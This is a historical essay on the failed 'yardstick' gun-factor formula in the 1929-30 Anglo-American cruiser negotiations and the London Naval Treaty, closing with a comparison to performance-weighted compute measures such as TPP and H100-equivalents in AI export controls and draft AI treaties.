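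Hoover was just as cautious at Rapidan in October. He made no formal offer on the three ships, but suggested in a memorandum that eighteen heavy and seventeen light cruisers might be enough for the United States. He wanted these figures kept confidential until the conference to avoid speculation. MacDonald reported that Hoover seemed as anxious as the British to reduce the American heavy cruisers to eighteen, but could not see how to do it while Britain insisted on 339,000 tons and fourteen replacements. Hoover had apparently stopped defending the calculation of 11 September within a month of asking for it.

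The preparations for London followed the same pattern. Joseph Cotton, the Under Secretary of State, did not want the General Board to write a report on the American position, because he thought its guidelines for Geneva had been too rigid. The State Department invited naval officers to answer questions instead. Braisted remarks that this method would produce "no embarrassing formal papers".

All this shows that the two men feared publicity, mostly about numbers of ships. They do not seem to have written down any fear of publishing the gun factor, though they would have had reason to. If senators had learned that Jones valued a ton of 6-inch cruiser at 0.96, they could have asked why the navy was so determined to have 8-inch ships. A much lower factor would have pleased supporters of the heavy cruiser but allowed Britain to keep more light ones. Fanning observes that political leaders at these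 conferences had to defend technical reports against critics at home as well as foreign experts with competing evidence. Both groups could have attacked a published gun factor.

### Why three ships mattered to Japan

Japan offers a better explanation of the deadlock in September. MacDonald expected the Japanese government to claim 70 percent of whatever the United States had in heavy cruisers. An American fleet of twenty-three would then entitle Japan to sixteen, one more than Britain planned to keep. (Price says that the sixteen came from the Washington ratio of 5:3, but that ratio would give fourteen. Hall, who has MacDonald calculating from a ratio of 5:3.5, must be right.)

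With twenty-one American ships, Japan's share would be 14.7, nearly equal to Britain's fifteen. With eighteen, it would be 12.6. MacDonald rounded that up to thirteen and thought Australia and New Zealand might tolerate it. He also hoped to persuade the Japanese to accept twelve.

The yardstick could not account for a Japanese claim to heavy cruisers in proportion to the American number. At Jones's gun factor, three heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons equal about four and a half new light cruisers of 7,000 tons. In a treaty between Britain and the United States alone, the Americans could take either and the balance would stay the same. But if Japan made such a claim, the three heavy ships would entitle it to about two more of its own, while the light ships would not. Any gun factor had this defect, however accurately the experts had worked it out.

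The three governments could in principle have applied Japan's ratio to total equivalent tons rather than to heavy cruisers. Hall says, however, that the Japanese cared most about the ratio in heavy cruisers and were more flexible about light ones. The British and Americans disagreed with Japan about the percentage, but they also cared most about heavy cruisers, which they regarded as offensive weapons, rather like battleships. They wanted to hold Japan to 60 percent in that class.

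The Americans originally planned for Japan to produce a yardstick too. Hall suspects they asked mainly to give the Japanese a sense of taking part, and says the British and American negotiators never consulted a Japanese formula. By 12 November Stimson was telling the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Debuchi, that "ratio" might be "an unfortunate word" at the conference. He suggested a settlement based on "actual conditions in ships". His immediate aim was to avoid an argument over 70 percent, but the suggestion left no obvious place for equivalent tons.

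MacDonald had been worried about Japan since July, and the Japanese claim was real. Debuchi asked Stimson to intercede with MacDonald on Japan's behalf. But in February 1930 Jones told the American delegation that the British were repeating "on a reduced scale" what they had tried at Geneva, by cutting the ships that suited the United States and increasing the ones that suited Britain. Braisted, who knows the American naval papers well, finds no sign that Jones or the General Board thought seriously about what Japan would demand. They may therefore have taken MacDonald's concern about Japan for an Admiralty pretext to hold down the number of American heavy cruisers.

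### What MacDonald wanted from parity

The Spectator reported in the autumn that the British government did not really mind what ships the United States built, but wanted definite limits so that the two countries could make an impression on the other naval powers. This fits Gibson's conclusion, in the message Dawes forwarded in August, that MacDonald did not need to worry about "exactly balancing the combat strength of the two fleets".

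The British figure of fifty cruisers did not come from a comparison with the American navy either. Hall shows that MacDonald started from the forty-nine cruisers, fifteen heavy and thirty-four light, that Britain would have in 1936 if it replaced nothing. He needed new construction to keep the dockyards employed and to prevent a large part of the fleet from wearing out at once, so he proposed to scrap and replace one extra ship a year and finish with fifty.

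Even this was too few for his own admirals. In January 1930 Sir Charles Madden still argued that Britain needed seventy cruisers, though he conceded that fifty might do "for a strictly limited period" if replacements continued steadily. A yardstick showing Britain ahead of the United States would not have persuaded him to give up ships he wanted for the trade routes.

The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929), published just after the Rapidan talks, called the resulting parity "a fiction" but said that precise relative strengths did not matter if both countries kept their promise to renounce war. A writer in a weekly could be more relaxed about this than MacDonald, who as Prime Minister had to satisfy the Admiralty. MacDonald's outlook explains why he could accept less than exact equality, but it does less to explain why the formula disappeared, since he kept asking to see it.

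### "Futility"

On 3 February 1930, about two weeks into the London conference, MacDonald told Stimson that Britain could not possibly accept more than eighteen American heavy cruisers. The next day the American delegation questioned Jones for the last time. Braisted records that Stimson remarked on "the futility" of the yardstick. Jones replied that it was meant only for specific programmes at a particular time.

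Jones's reply fairly describes what he had suggested in February 1929, and it begins a reasonable defence. Braisted credits the yardstick with bringing the two governments back to negotiations and eventually to agreement. In April 1929 neither side could reopen the cruiser question without going back on what it had said at Geneva. A formula that nobody had seen let both accept parity first and argue about ships afterwards. In the autumn compromise, Britain got a larger total in return for the United States getting more of the largest cruisers. This rested on the same idea of compensation as the yardstick, and the governments reached it without agreeing on a gun factor.

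The formula may also have lowered the American total. The General Board had first asked for 339,000 tons of cruisers, and Ghormley's calculation helped reduce this to 315,500. That was a cut of 23,500 tons, at least on paper, although the British never checked the calculation.

By November Dawes was playing down the remaining gap, but its small size does not explain why the formula was no help in closing it. The dispute was over whether 30,000 tons of cruisers should carry 8-inch or 6-inch guns, which was exactly the kind of problem that a gun factor was supposed to solve.

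The documents best support two explanations. First, the Americans never gave the British a formula to accept or reject, because its factors could decide the result and the Americans preferred to choose factors that suited the fleet they wanted. Gibson's conversation in June and MacDonald's complaint in August are good evidence for this, although the reason for the secrecy is an inference. Second, once the dispute had narrowed to three ships, Japan's claim made the number of heavy cruisers more important than any total in equivalent tons. MacDonald gave this reason in writing and held to it for months. The board's hostility and the fear of publicity made it easier for Hoover and Stimson to drop the yardstick, but they could probably have overcome both if the formula had seemed likely to settle the dispute.

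How the American delegation settled on eighteen heavy cruisers fits this reading. Senator Reed drew up an outline in late January. According to Hall, when the naval advisers argued over whether to go below twenty-one, Admiral Pratt ruled that the plan must use eighteen, the number Reed and the other civilians wanted. The General Board would accept eighteen only if both countries came down to 250,000 tons. That is almost exactly the combined tonnage of eighteen heavy cruisers and the ten Omahas, which left almost no room for new light cruisers, so the board was in effect refusing to trade heavy cruisers for them.

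Hoover approved the delegation's plan on 5 February. Braisted says the plan replaced the three heavy cruisers by raising the allowance of new light cruisers from 35,000 tons to 70,000. Exchanging 30,000 tons of heavy cruisers for 35,000 tons of light ones implies a gun factor of about 0.86. A newspaper report in Papers Past instead described Stimson's public offer as an American lead of three heavy cruisers against a British lead of 42,000 tons in small ones, which implies a factor of about 0.71. Neither figure came from Jones's formula or the board's.

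## What did the London treaty of 1930 use instead, and how did that hold up?

The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930 divided cruisers into two classes by gun calibre and limited each class in plain tons. It contained no formula for equivalent tons, but it kept one rate of exchange between heavy and light cruisers, which only the United States could use.

### The settlement of February

Stimson cabled the American plan to Hoover on 4 February 1930, in a telegram printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Papers relating to the foreign relations of the United States, 1930* (1930). All seven delegates now believed that insisting on twenty-one heavy cruisers would seriously endanger the conference. Jones approved of the rest of the plan but still thought the three ships essential. In a message to a fellow senator, Reed explained the decision by arguing that if Japan based its claim on a larger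 American force, Australia and New Zealand would build heavy cruisers of their own, leaving the United States equal to Great Britain but not to the British Empire.

The plan gave the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, the ten Omahas and 76,500 tons of new light cruisers, 327,000 tons in all. The General Board's September plan had included 35,000 tons of new light cruisers, so the delegation was trading three heavy cruisers for 41,500 tons of light ones. That implies a gun factor of about 0.72. (Braisted's figure of 70,000 tons for the new light cruisers may really be the tonnage of the Omahas, which was 70,500.)

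The United States had not started building any of the heavy cruisers it was giving up. Congress had authorised twenty-three, so a press report in Papers Past put the number given up at five and described the sacrifice as "exclusively in blueprints".

The plan let each country copy the other's cruiser fleet if it chose. The United States could drop to fifteen heavy cruisers and add 42,000 tons of light ones, which would bring it to Britain's total of 339,000 tons. Britain could have eighteen heavy cruisers if it reduced its total to 327,000 tons. Senator Joseph Robinson, another delegate, credited the idea to Claude Swanson, the senior Democrat on the Senate Naval Affairs Committee.

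Under this arrangement, the two governments did not have to agree on which fleet was stronger, the problem that had defeated the yardstick. A government that thought it had the worse fleet could switch to the other's. In practice, switching would have taken years and a lot of money, and Britain already had most of its ships. But the offer was easy to explain to a legislature, unlike the yardstick.

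### Two classes of cruiser

NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the final text. The treaty defined a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a battleship or aircraft carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun larger than 5.1 inches. Cruisers with any gun above 6.1 inches went into sub-category (a), heavy cruisers, and the rest into sub-category (b), light cruisers. The 6.1-inch figure is 155 millimetres, a calibre the French navy used.

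All five powers at the conference signed the treaty, but France and Italy did not accept the part that limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The other three agreed not to exceed these limits on 31 December 1936:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, maximum number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
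| All cruisers, tons (sum) | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. It also delayed completion of the last three American heavy cruisers, the sixteenth until at least 1936, the seventeenth until 1937 and the eighteenth until 1938. The Americans would therefore have at most 160,000 tons of heavy cruisers in service when the treaty expired, and Japan would have nearly 68 percent of that tonnage. This delay let the Japanese government tell its navy that it had almost 70 percent for the life of the treaty, even though the American government could tell the Senate that it had held Japan to 60 percent.

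Because the treaty classified cruisers by gun calibre, Britain's four Hawkins-class ships, which carried 7.5-inch guns, counted as heavy cruisers. They would have put Britain over its limit of fifteen, and it agreed to dispose of them by the end of 1936. *Statement About the London Naval Conference* (Hoover, 1930) describes them as "four 8-inch gun cruisers", which misstates their calibre but reflects how the treaty treated them.

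The limits were also well above what the three navies had afloat. In April 1930 Kenworthy asked in the Commons for the tonnage of cruisers already built and less than twenty years old. According to Hansard (1930), Alexander gave 327,111 tons for the British Empire, 90,500 for the United States and 166,815 for Japan. Kenworthy pointed out that all three fleets would grow. Alexander called this most unfair, because it ignored ships under construction and the programmes the treaty had cut short. Both were right, but although the treaty was for the "limitation and reduction" of armaments, on Alexander's figures it allowed the American cruiser force to more than triple.

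### Age without an age factor

Under the treaty, a ship counted at its full tonnage for as long as its owner kept it, whereas the yardstick would have reduced its value every year. Age determined only when the owner could replace the ship. A cruiser of more than 3,000 tons became "over-age" 20 years after completion if it was laid down after 1919, or 16 years if it was laid down earlier.

The February plan had set 20 years for all cruisers. The treaty does not explain the shorter life for older ships, but it suited Britain, whose light cruisers had seen hard service in the war. A D-class cruiser completed in 1918 would become over-age in 1934 instead of 1938, and Britain could lay down its replacement three years earlier, in 1931.

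To stop Britain from renewing its whole fleet at once, the treaty allowed it to complete only 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers before the end of 1936, apart from ships already under construction. In the February plan, 91,000 tons meant fourteen ships. MacDonald therefore got the fourteen replacements that had annoyed Stimson so much the previous August.

Each government also had to notify the others within a month of laying down or completing a ship. It had to report the ship's class, standard displacement, main dimensions, draught and the calibre of its largest gun. The list did not include the number of guns, the armour or the speed.

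### The rate that survived

Article 18 let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. A heavy cruiser was 10,000 tons, so the implied gun factor is 10,000 divided by 15,166, or about 0.66.

| Heavy cruisers built | Heavy cruisers, tons | Light cruisers, tons | Total, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| 17 | 170,000 | 158,666 | 328,666 |
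| 16 | 160,000 | 173,832 | 333,832 |
| 15 | 150,000 | 188,998 | 338,998 |

The figure of 15,166 tons per exchange almost certainly came from the gap between the American and British totals. Fifteen heavy cruisers and the basic light-cruiser allowance come to 293,500 tons, 45,500 short of Britain's 339,000. A third of that gap is 15,166⅔ tons, so three exchanges bring the American total to within 2 tons of Britain's.

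The same calculation explains why the rate changed after February. The February plan allowed the United States 147,000 tons of light cruisers alongside its eighteen heavy ones, leaving a gap of 42,000 tons, or 14,000 for each of the three heavy cruisers that could be exchanged. The final treaty cut the basic allowance by 3,500 tons but kept the target of 339,000, so the implied gun factor fell from 0.71 to 0.66 without anyone having to reassess the guns. The treaty's only exchange rate was what remained after the negotiators had settled everything else, much as Gibson had said the yardstick could be.

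By Jones's formula, the exchange favored the United States. At his gun factor of 0.96, a heavy cruiser is worth about 10,400 tons of new light cruisers, and the treaty offered about 15,200. If the navy had believed its formula, it should have wanted to make all three exchanges at once, but it did not. In September the General Board had been willing to give up 50,500 tons of light cruisers to get three heavy ones, so 45,500 tons was not enough to persuade it to give up three.

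The United States never used the option. It built all eighteen heavy cruisers, the last of which, the Wichita, entered service in 1939. This is fair evidence that the navy valued a ton of light cruiser at less than 0.66 tons of heavy cruiser, though cost may also have mattered, since 15,166 tons of new ships cost more to build and man than 10,000.

The February plan had given Britain the reverse option, at the same rate. The treaty left this out, and Britain probably did not mind, since MacDonald had spent months trying to limit the number of heavy cruisers. Rear Admiral Robison told the senators that Japan hoped the United States would use its option and stop at fifteen heavy cruisers, because Japan's twelve would then be 80 percent of the American number.

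### Moving tons between light cruisers and destroyers

Article 17 allowed each country to move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 percent of the limit for the class that received it. Britain could add 19,220 tons to its light cruisers, enough for about four ships the size of the D class, if it gave up the same tonnage of destroyers. The United States could add 14,350 tons and Japan 10,045. Transfers from light cruisers to destroyers were limited to 15,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 10,550 for Japan.

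The treaty counted transfers between light cruisers and destroyers ton for ton. In July 1929 Stimson had suggested a 10 percent discount between the two types, but the treaty instead kept the transfers small, so that an unfair rate could do little harm. If a ton of destroyer was really worth 10 percent less than a ton of light cruiser, Britain could gain at most the equivalent of about 1,900 tons.

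The treaty gave navies no general right to transfer heavy-cruiser tonnage. The British had proposed in February that some 8-inch tonnage be allowed to move into the 6-inch class, according to the report in Papers Past, but only the American option survived. To prevent other ways of shifting tonnage, the American government exchanged notes with Japan and Britain in May and June. The notes, which NavWeaps prints after the treaty, confirmed that a navy could replace an old cruiser only with one from the same sub-category. Britain agreed but made an exception for its 7.5-inch ships, some of whose tonnage it meant to replace with 6-inch cruisers.

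### The objections in the Senate

Many of the officers who testified to the Senate Naval Affairs Committee in May 1930 objected to having two classes at all. According to the U.S. Senate abstract, Rear Admiral Reeves complained that the treaty took away the right to decide "the type of ship that best meets our needs", which the General Board had always considered fundamental. Rear Admiral Coontz predicted that the United States would never get rid of the division at a later conference. Rear Admiral Moffett also regretted the division but said there would have been no agreement without it. Adams explained that every other country except Italy, which had expressed no opinion, wanted to divide the class.

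Nine witnesses said that the treaty would not give parity with Britain by the end of 1936, and four said that it would. The critics' best argument was that the United States had to choose between kinds of parity. Admiral Hughes said that building eighteen heavy cruisers would leave the United States with less tonnage than Britain. Rear Admiral Hough said that building fifteen would give it equal tonnage but many ships that did not suit it. Reeves added that Britain could have about 88,000 more tons of cruisers built or under construction when the treaty expired, because it could keep old ships in service until their replacements were ready.

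Pratt answered that only two American heavy cruisers would be unfinished, and that both would be under construction, one a year from completion and the other two years. He also thought the option was better than the General Board's plan because it offered equal tonnage without obliging the navy to build any cruiser smaller than 10,000 tons. Pratt regarded the treaty's lack of a lower size limit for light cruisers as an American success, and this turned out to be one of the most important features of the cruiser articles.

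The increase in Japan's share worried the officers even more. Nineteen witnesses found it unsatisfactory, mostly because they thought even the old ratio of 5:3 gave the United States no more than an even chance in the western Pacific. Adams replied that Japan had kept building while the United States had not, so the Americans were asking Japan to stop and wait for them to catch up. He thought the result was a fair compromise. Rear Admiral Hepburn disliked the ratio in destroyers but agreed that nobody could expect Japan to do more than stop where it was.

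Robison made perhaps the sharpest point about the guns when he said that if the British and Japanese really thought the 6-inch cruiser was better, they would not have taken such care to stop the United States from building 8-inch ones. This is hard to answer as a criticism of Britain's public arguments, but it is a weaker objection to the treaty, which also limited Japan's 8-inch cruisers.

The witnesses also disagreed about what the division meant in law. Article 21 let a country raise its limits if it felt threatened by naval building by a power outside the agreement, such as France, and the other two could then make a proportionate increase "in the category or categories specified". Adams and Jones believed that if Britain used this clause to build light cruisers, the United States could respond with heavy ones. Pratt, Captain Smyth and Commander Harold Train, a General Board adviser,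 believed the United States could respond only with light ones. The question divided both the treaty's supporters and its opponents.

Hoover defended the exchange of guns for tonnage that summer. He said the dispute was over whether to have 30,000 more tons of 8-inch cruisers or 38,500 more tons of 6-inch cruisers, and that naval advisers were "sharply divided" about it. That phrase overstated how even the split was, since nineteen witnesses were on one side and four on the other. Hoover's figures compare the treaty with the General Board's plan and imply a gun factor of 0.78, which is separate from the rate in Article 18.

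The Senate approved the treaty on 21 July by 58 votes to 9, well over the two-thirds it needed, even though the admirals had won most of the technical argument. TIME reported that Frederick Hale, the chairman of the Naval Affairs Committee and one of the nine, had set up miniature cruiser guns in a corner of the chamber. Hiram Johnson, another opponent, proposed a reservation that would have let the United States build either 8-inch or 6-inch cruisers regardless of the treaty's limits. Timaru Herald's *London Naval Treaty* (1930) records that the reservation failed by 57 votes to 8.

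### Fifteen guns

The calibre line soon led Japan to build a kind of ship that few of the negotiators had expected. Japan had no room for new heavy cruisers. Stimson's February telegram, in the U.S. Department of State volume, lists twelve Japanese ships, built or under construction, that totalled exactly 108,400 tons, the treaty limit. Japan could still replace old light cruisers, and it chose very powerful replacements. The four ships of the Mogami class each carried fifteen 155-millimetre guns, the largest calibre the treaty allowed on a light cruiser. Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, but they turned out well above that.

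The United States answered with the Brooklyn class, which also had fifteen 6-inch guns, on a hull of nearly 10,000 tons. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, describes the Brooklyn as a product of the treaty and notes that light cruisers could still be as large as 10,000 tons. Britain, which had wanted many small cruisers, felt obliged to build the Southampton class, with twelve 6-inch guns on about 9,100 tons. Britain's 91,000 tons of replacements would have been enough for ten ships of that size instead of fourteen smaller ones.

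A few years earlier, seven of the nine officers who took up the question had told the Senate that a 10,000-ton ship with 6-inch guns could not equal one with 8-inch guns. Rear Admiral Day saw no advantage in building such a ship, according to the U.S. Senate abstract. Robison observed that no existing ship could bring as many 6-inch guns to bear as the heavy cruiser Salt Lake City could 8-inch guns, of which it had ten. The judgment of the two who disagreed, Yarnell and Hepburn, looks better in hindsight, although Yarnell had expected a 6-inch ship to carry only twelve guns.

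The extra three guns change the earlier comparison of weight of fire. The table gives the 6-inch ship's weight of fire as a fraction of a nine-gun heavy cruiser's.

| Conditions | Twelve 6-inch guns | Fifteen 6-inch guns |
|---|---|---|
| Short range, 6-inch guns firing 8 rounds a minute | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| Short range, 6-inch guns firing 6 rounds a minute | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 12,000 yards, all guns firing 3 rounds a minute | 0.54 | 0.67 |

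At 12,000 yards the new figure is almost the same as the gun factor implied by Article 18. The match is a coincidence, but it means that 45,500 tons of Brooklyns could fire about the same weight of shells at that distance as three heavy cruisers, and far more at short range. The calculation leaves out accuracy and armour, both of which favoured the 8-inch gun. The navy evidently still thought they mattered, because it designed the Wichita with nine 8-inch guns on a modified Brooklyn hull.

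Japan showed even more clearly that it preferred the 8-inch gun. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan had refused to join a successor. In 1939 and 1940 the Japanese navy replaced the five triple turrets on each Mogami-class cruiser with five twin 8-inch turrets. It also completed two later ships with 8-inch guns, although they were originally designed for 155-millimetre guns. By then Japan had eighteen heavy cruisers, as many as the United States.

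### Would a gun factor have lasted longer?

The calibre line quickly failed as a measure of fighting strength, since by the late 1930s a "light" cruiser could be as large as a heavy one and outshoot it at close quarters. It worked better as a rule that governments could check and obey. Although the Mogamis are sometimes taken as proof that the line failed, Japan did not give them 8-inch guns while the treaty was in force. Japan did break the tonnage rules by reporting false displacement figures, but a yardstick would have depended on those figures too.

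A fixed gun factor would probably have done worse. It took no account of the number of guns, so designers could have fitted fifteen to a ship and still received the full discount. Under the treaty, the four Mogamis, at their declared total of 34,000 tons, used up 34,000 tons of Japan's light-cruiser allowance. With a gun factor of 0.66, they would have counted as about 22,400 equivalent tons, and Japan could have built two more of them within the 34,000 equivalent tons that four heavy cruisers of the same size would have used.

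Jones's factor of 0.96 would have avoided most of that problem, but it would have made a switch to larger guns look minor. Refitting all four Mogamis with 8-inch guns would have added only 1,360 equivalent tons to the Japanese total, about the weight of one destroyer. Under the London treaty, the same change would have given Japan sixteen heavy cruisers, clearly exceeding its limit of twelve.

However, the line between heavy and light cruisers itself encouraged navies to build large 6-inch cruisers, because it closed the heavy class but allowed light cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. A formula covering all cruisers would have left navies freer to build what they thought best. The governments could also have raised a gun factor at the conference due in 1935, once fifteen-gun ships appeared. But they had failed to agree on a factor in 1929, even before the Mogamis and Brooklyns existed, and raising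 it would have cost money for whichever navy had built the most light cruisers under the old factor.

When Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936, they kept the division of cruisers by gun calibre and added a second limit to fix its weakness. They agreed not to start any heavy cruisers, or any light cruisers above 8,000 tons, until 1943. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that they also kept the same replacement ages for cruisers. The size limit would have ruled out any more Brooklyn-class cruisers, but Japan had not signed.

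## What does the episode suggest for weighted measures of computing power?

A treaty to limit artificial intelligence would need a unit of measurement, just as the naval treaties did, and the simplest units have much the same faults as raw tonnage. Two published drafts would limit computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and also modelled its opening on the non-proliferation treaty. They do not make the comparison with cruisers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

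They chose computing power because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to build a leading AI model, so inspectors have something to find and count.

### Chips, operations and tons

Chips are the easiest thing to count, but they improve quickly. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short notes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip became about 21 percent more powerful in three months. A government limited to a fixed number of chips would buy the most powerful ones available, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton maximum after 1922.

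A treaty could count arithmetic operations instead. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. A training run is the process that sets a model's internal numbers, or parameters. Runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

Operations can differ in value as much as tons did. A chip can work with numbers 64, 16 or 8 bits long, and it handles shorter numbers faster but less precisely. It also has to fetch data from memory before it can calculate. A count of operations leaves out the speed at which it does this, called memory bandwidth, just as a cruiser's standard tonnage left out its fuel.

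A performance-weighted compute metric is meant to correct for such differences by counting chips or computation according to their estimated usefulness. The United States has used metrics of this kind since the 1990s to decide which computers and chips need an export licence.

### Two American formulas

In April 2006 the export-control office of the US Commerce Department adopted a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance:

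APP = (R₁ × W₁) + (R₂ × W₂) + …

The formula has one term for each processor in the computer. R is the number of 64-bit operations the processor can perform each second, in trillions. W is a weight of 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The licensing threshold was 0.75, so a vector computer reached it at 0.83 trillion operations a second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

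The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains these weights. Officials considered benchmark results and the better performance of vector machines on "some important applications". They described 0.3 as "a rough approximation" over a representative range of uses. The 0.3 weight was therefore an average over tasks, as any gun factor had to be, but officials had test results to average.

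Since 1999 people had suggested alternatives to the old formula, from counting processors to more rigorous formulas that might include memory or network bandwidth. Officials decided that all of these were hard to define or would need even more confidential data from manufacturers. The formula they chose was supposed to be easier to calculate than the old one, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide to it, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), is 32 pages long.

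The old formula had included operations on short numbers. By 2006 cheap processors performed these routinely for sound and video, and counting them could overstate a computer's scientific value by up to a factor of two, so the new formula left them out. That made sense for the scientific work officials had in mind, but AI relies heavily on short numbers, so a formula that excludes them is a poor measure of a chip's value for AI.

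The current measure for AI chips, Total Processing Performance, or TPP, does count them:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, Scher and colleagues give 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is 494.5 trillion steps, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The formula counts an 8-bit operation as exactly half a 16-bit one, so if the chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, its TPP stays the same. This weighting is a convention and doesn't measure how useful the two kinds of operation are.

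The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records how the office simplified its entry for AI chips that October. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has checked more than 900 chips against three criteria: total performance, performance density (total performance relative to the chip's area) and the use for which the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip. The third criterion resembles the suggestion in August 1929 that cruisers meant for policing the seas should count for less, and it has the same weakness, since a buyer can use a chip for something else.

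TPP was still in use in late 2026. The version of the regulations on CustomsMobile in August required anyone applying to export AI chips to state the shipment's total TPP.

### When the weaker chip is faster

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rules, which restricted chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H20's TPP is far below that threshold, but its memory is faster than the H100's.

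| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a fraction of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 3,350 | 4,000 | 1.19 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |

For training, where the number of operations matters most, one H100 can do the work of up to 6.7 H20s. For inference, which means running a finished model, the H20 can outperform the H100.

Suppose each chip runs a model with 30 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, so it takes up 30 gigabytes. A user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Processing the prompt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 600 trillion operations in all. This takes the H100 0.3 seconds and the H20 2 seconds.

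The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it fetches the whole model from memory. That takes the H100 about 9.0 milliseconds and the H20 7.5. The H20 gains about 1.5 milliseconds on every token, so it finishes first if the answer is longer than about 1,200 tokens.

The H20 loses this advantage when many people use the chip at once. A chip can fetch the model once and write a token for every user, but it has to do the arithmetic for each user separately. With more than about 44 users, the H100 writes faster as well. (These figures assume that both chips run at their theoretical speeds, and they leave out the memory that each conversation needs.)

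The H20's weight could therefore be anything from 0.15 to 1.19, depending on what people use it for. If one country had 100,000 H100s and another had 400,000 H20s, their totals would be equal at a weight of 0.25. Weighting by TPP puts the first country well ahead, while weighting by memory bandwidth puts the second ahead by a larger margin. The gun factor could reverse the cruiser totals in the same way, although the experts disagreed about the value of guns for only one activity, fighting.

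American regulators have since added memory bandwidth as a second test. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption against sales to China with case-by-case review, on certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip has to pass both tests, so regulators don't need to decide how much bandwidth is worth how much arithmetic. Similarly, in 1936 the naval powers kept the calibre line and added a limit on the size of light cruisers.

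Officials evidently started with particular chips and fitted the numbers in these rules to them, rather than deriving the numbers from a general theory of what makes a chip useful. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes a 25 percent American tariff on chips that fall within two narrow bands of TPP and bandwidth, one of which runs from a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100. The bands are meant to catch two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are also the examples in the January rule. Gibson thought the negotiators could fit the yardstick's numbers in more or less the same way.

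### The H100 as a measuring stick

Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* used the unit to report the world's total computing capacity in January 2026. Scher and colleagues also use it in their treaty, which defines one H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824. They call the H100 "a fine and precedented measuring stick". It plays much the same role as the 10,000-ton cruiser in Stimson's telegrams.

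The draft would forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a secret training run on such a cluster would be very slow.

Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters in training but think it matters less than operations per second. They include it as a separate limit rather than as a factor in the measure. A cluster also counts as too large if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit on operations alone would allow a cluster of 106 H20s, but the memory limit allows only 13.

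The proposed rule for low-precision numbers is similar. Inspectors adding up the operations in a training run would count either the actual number or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore could not lower the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

Weighted units can also serve as national allowances, which is closer to what Hoover wanted from equivalent tons. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that used TPP to ration chips among countries. One exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s or more than 11,000 H20s. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, objected that the methods behind the country allocations were ambiguous. The Trump administration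 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

### A measure built around one use

TPP leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index for Epoch AI that includes both. The index estimates how much inference a chip can do, particularly for AI agents, which work through long tasks using software tools.

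Epoch's index gives very different results from a count of operations. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, on Epoch's estimates, Nvidia's newer GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for this kind of work but only 2.5 times its speed in 8-bit operations. If a treaty gave one country 250,000 H100s and another 100,000 GB300s, the two would be equal in 8-bit operations, but the second would have about ten times the capacity on Epoch's index.

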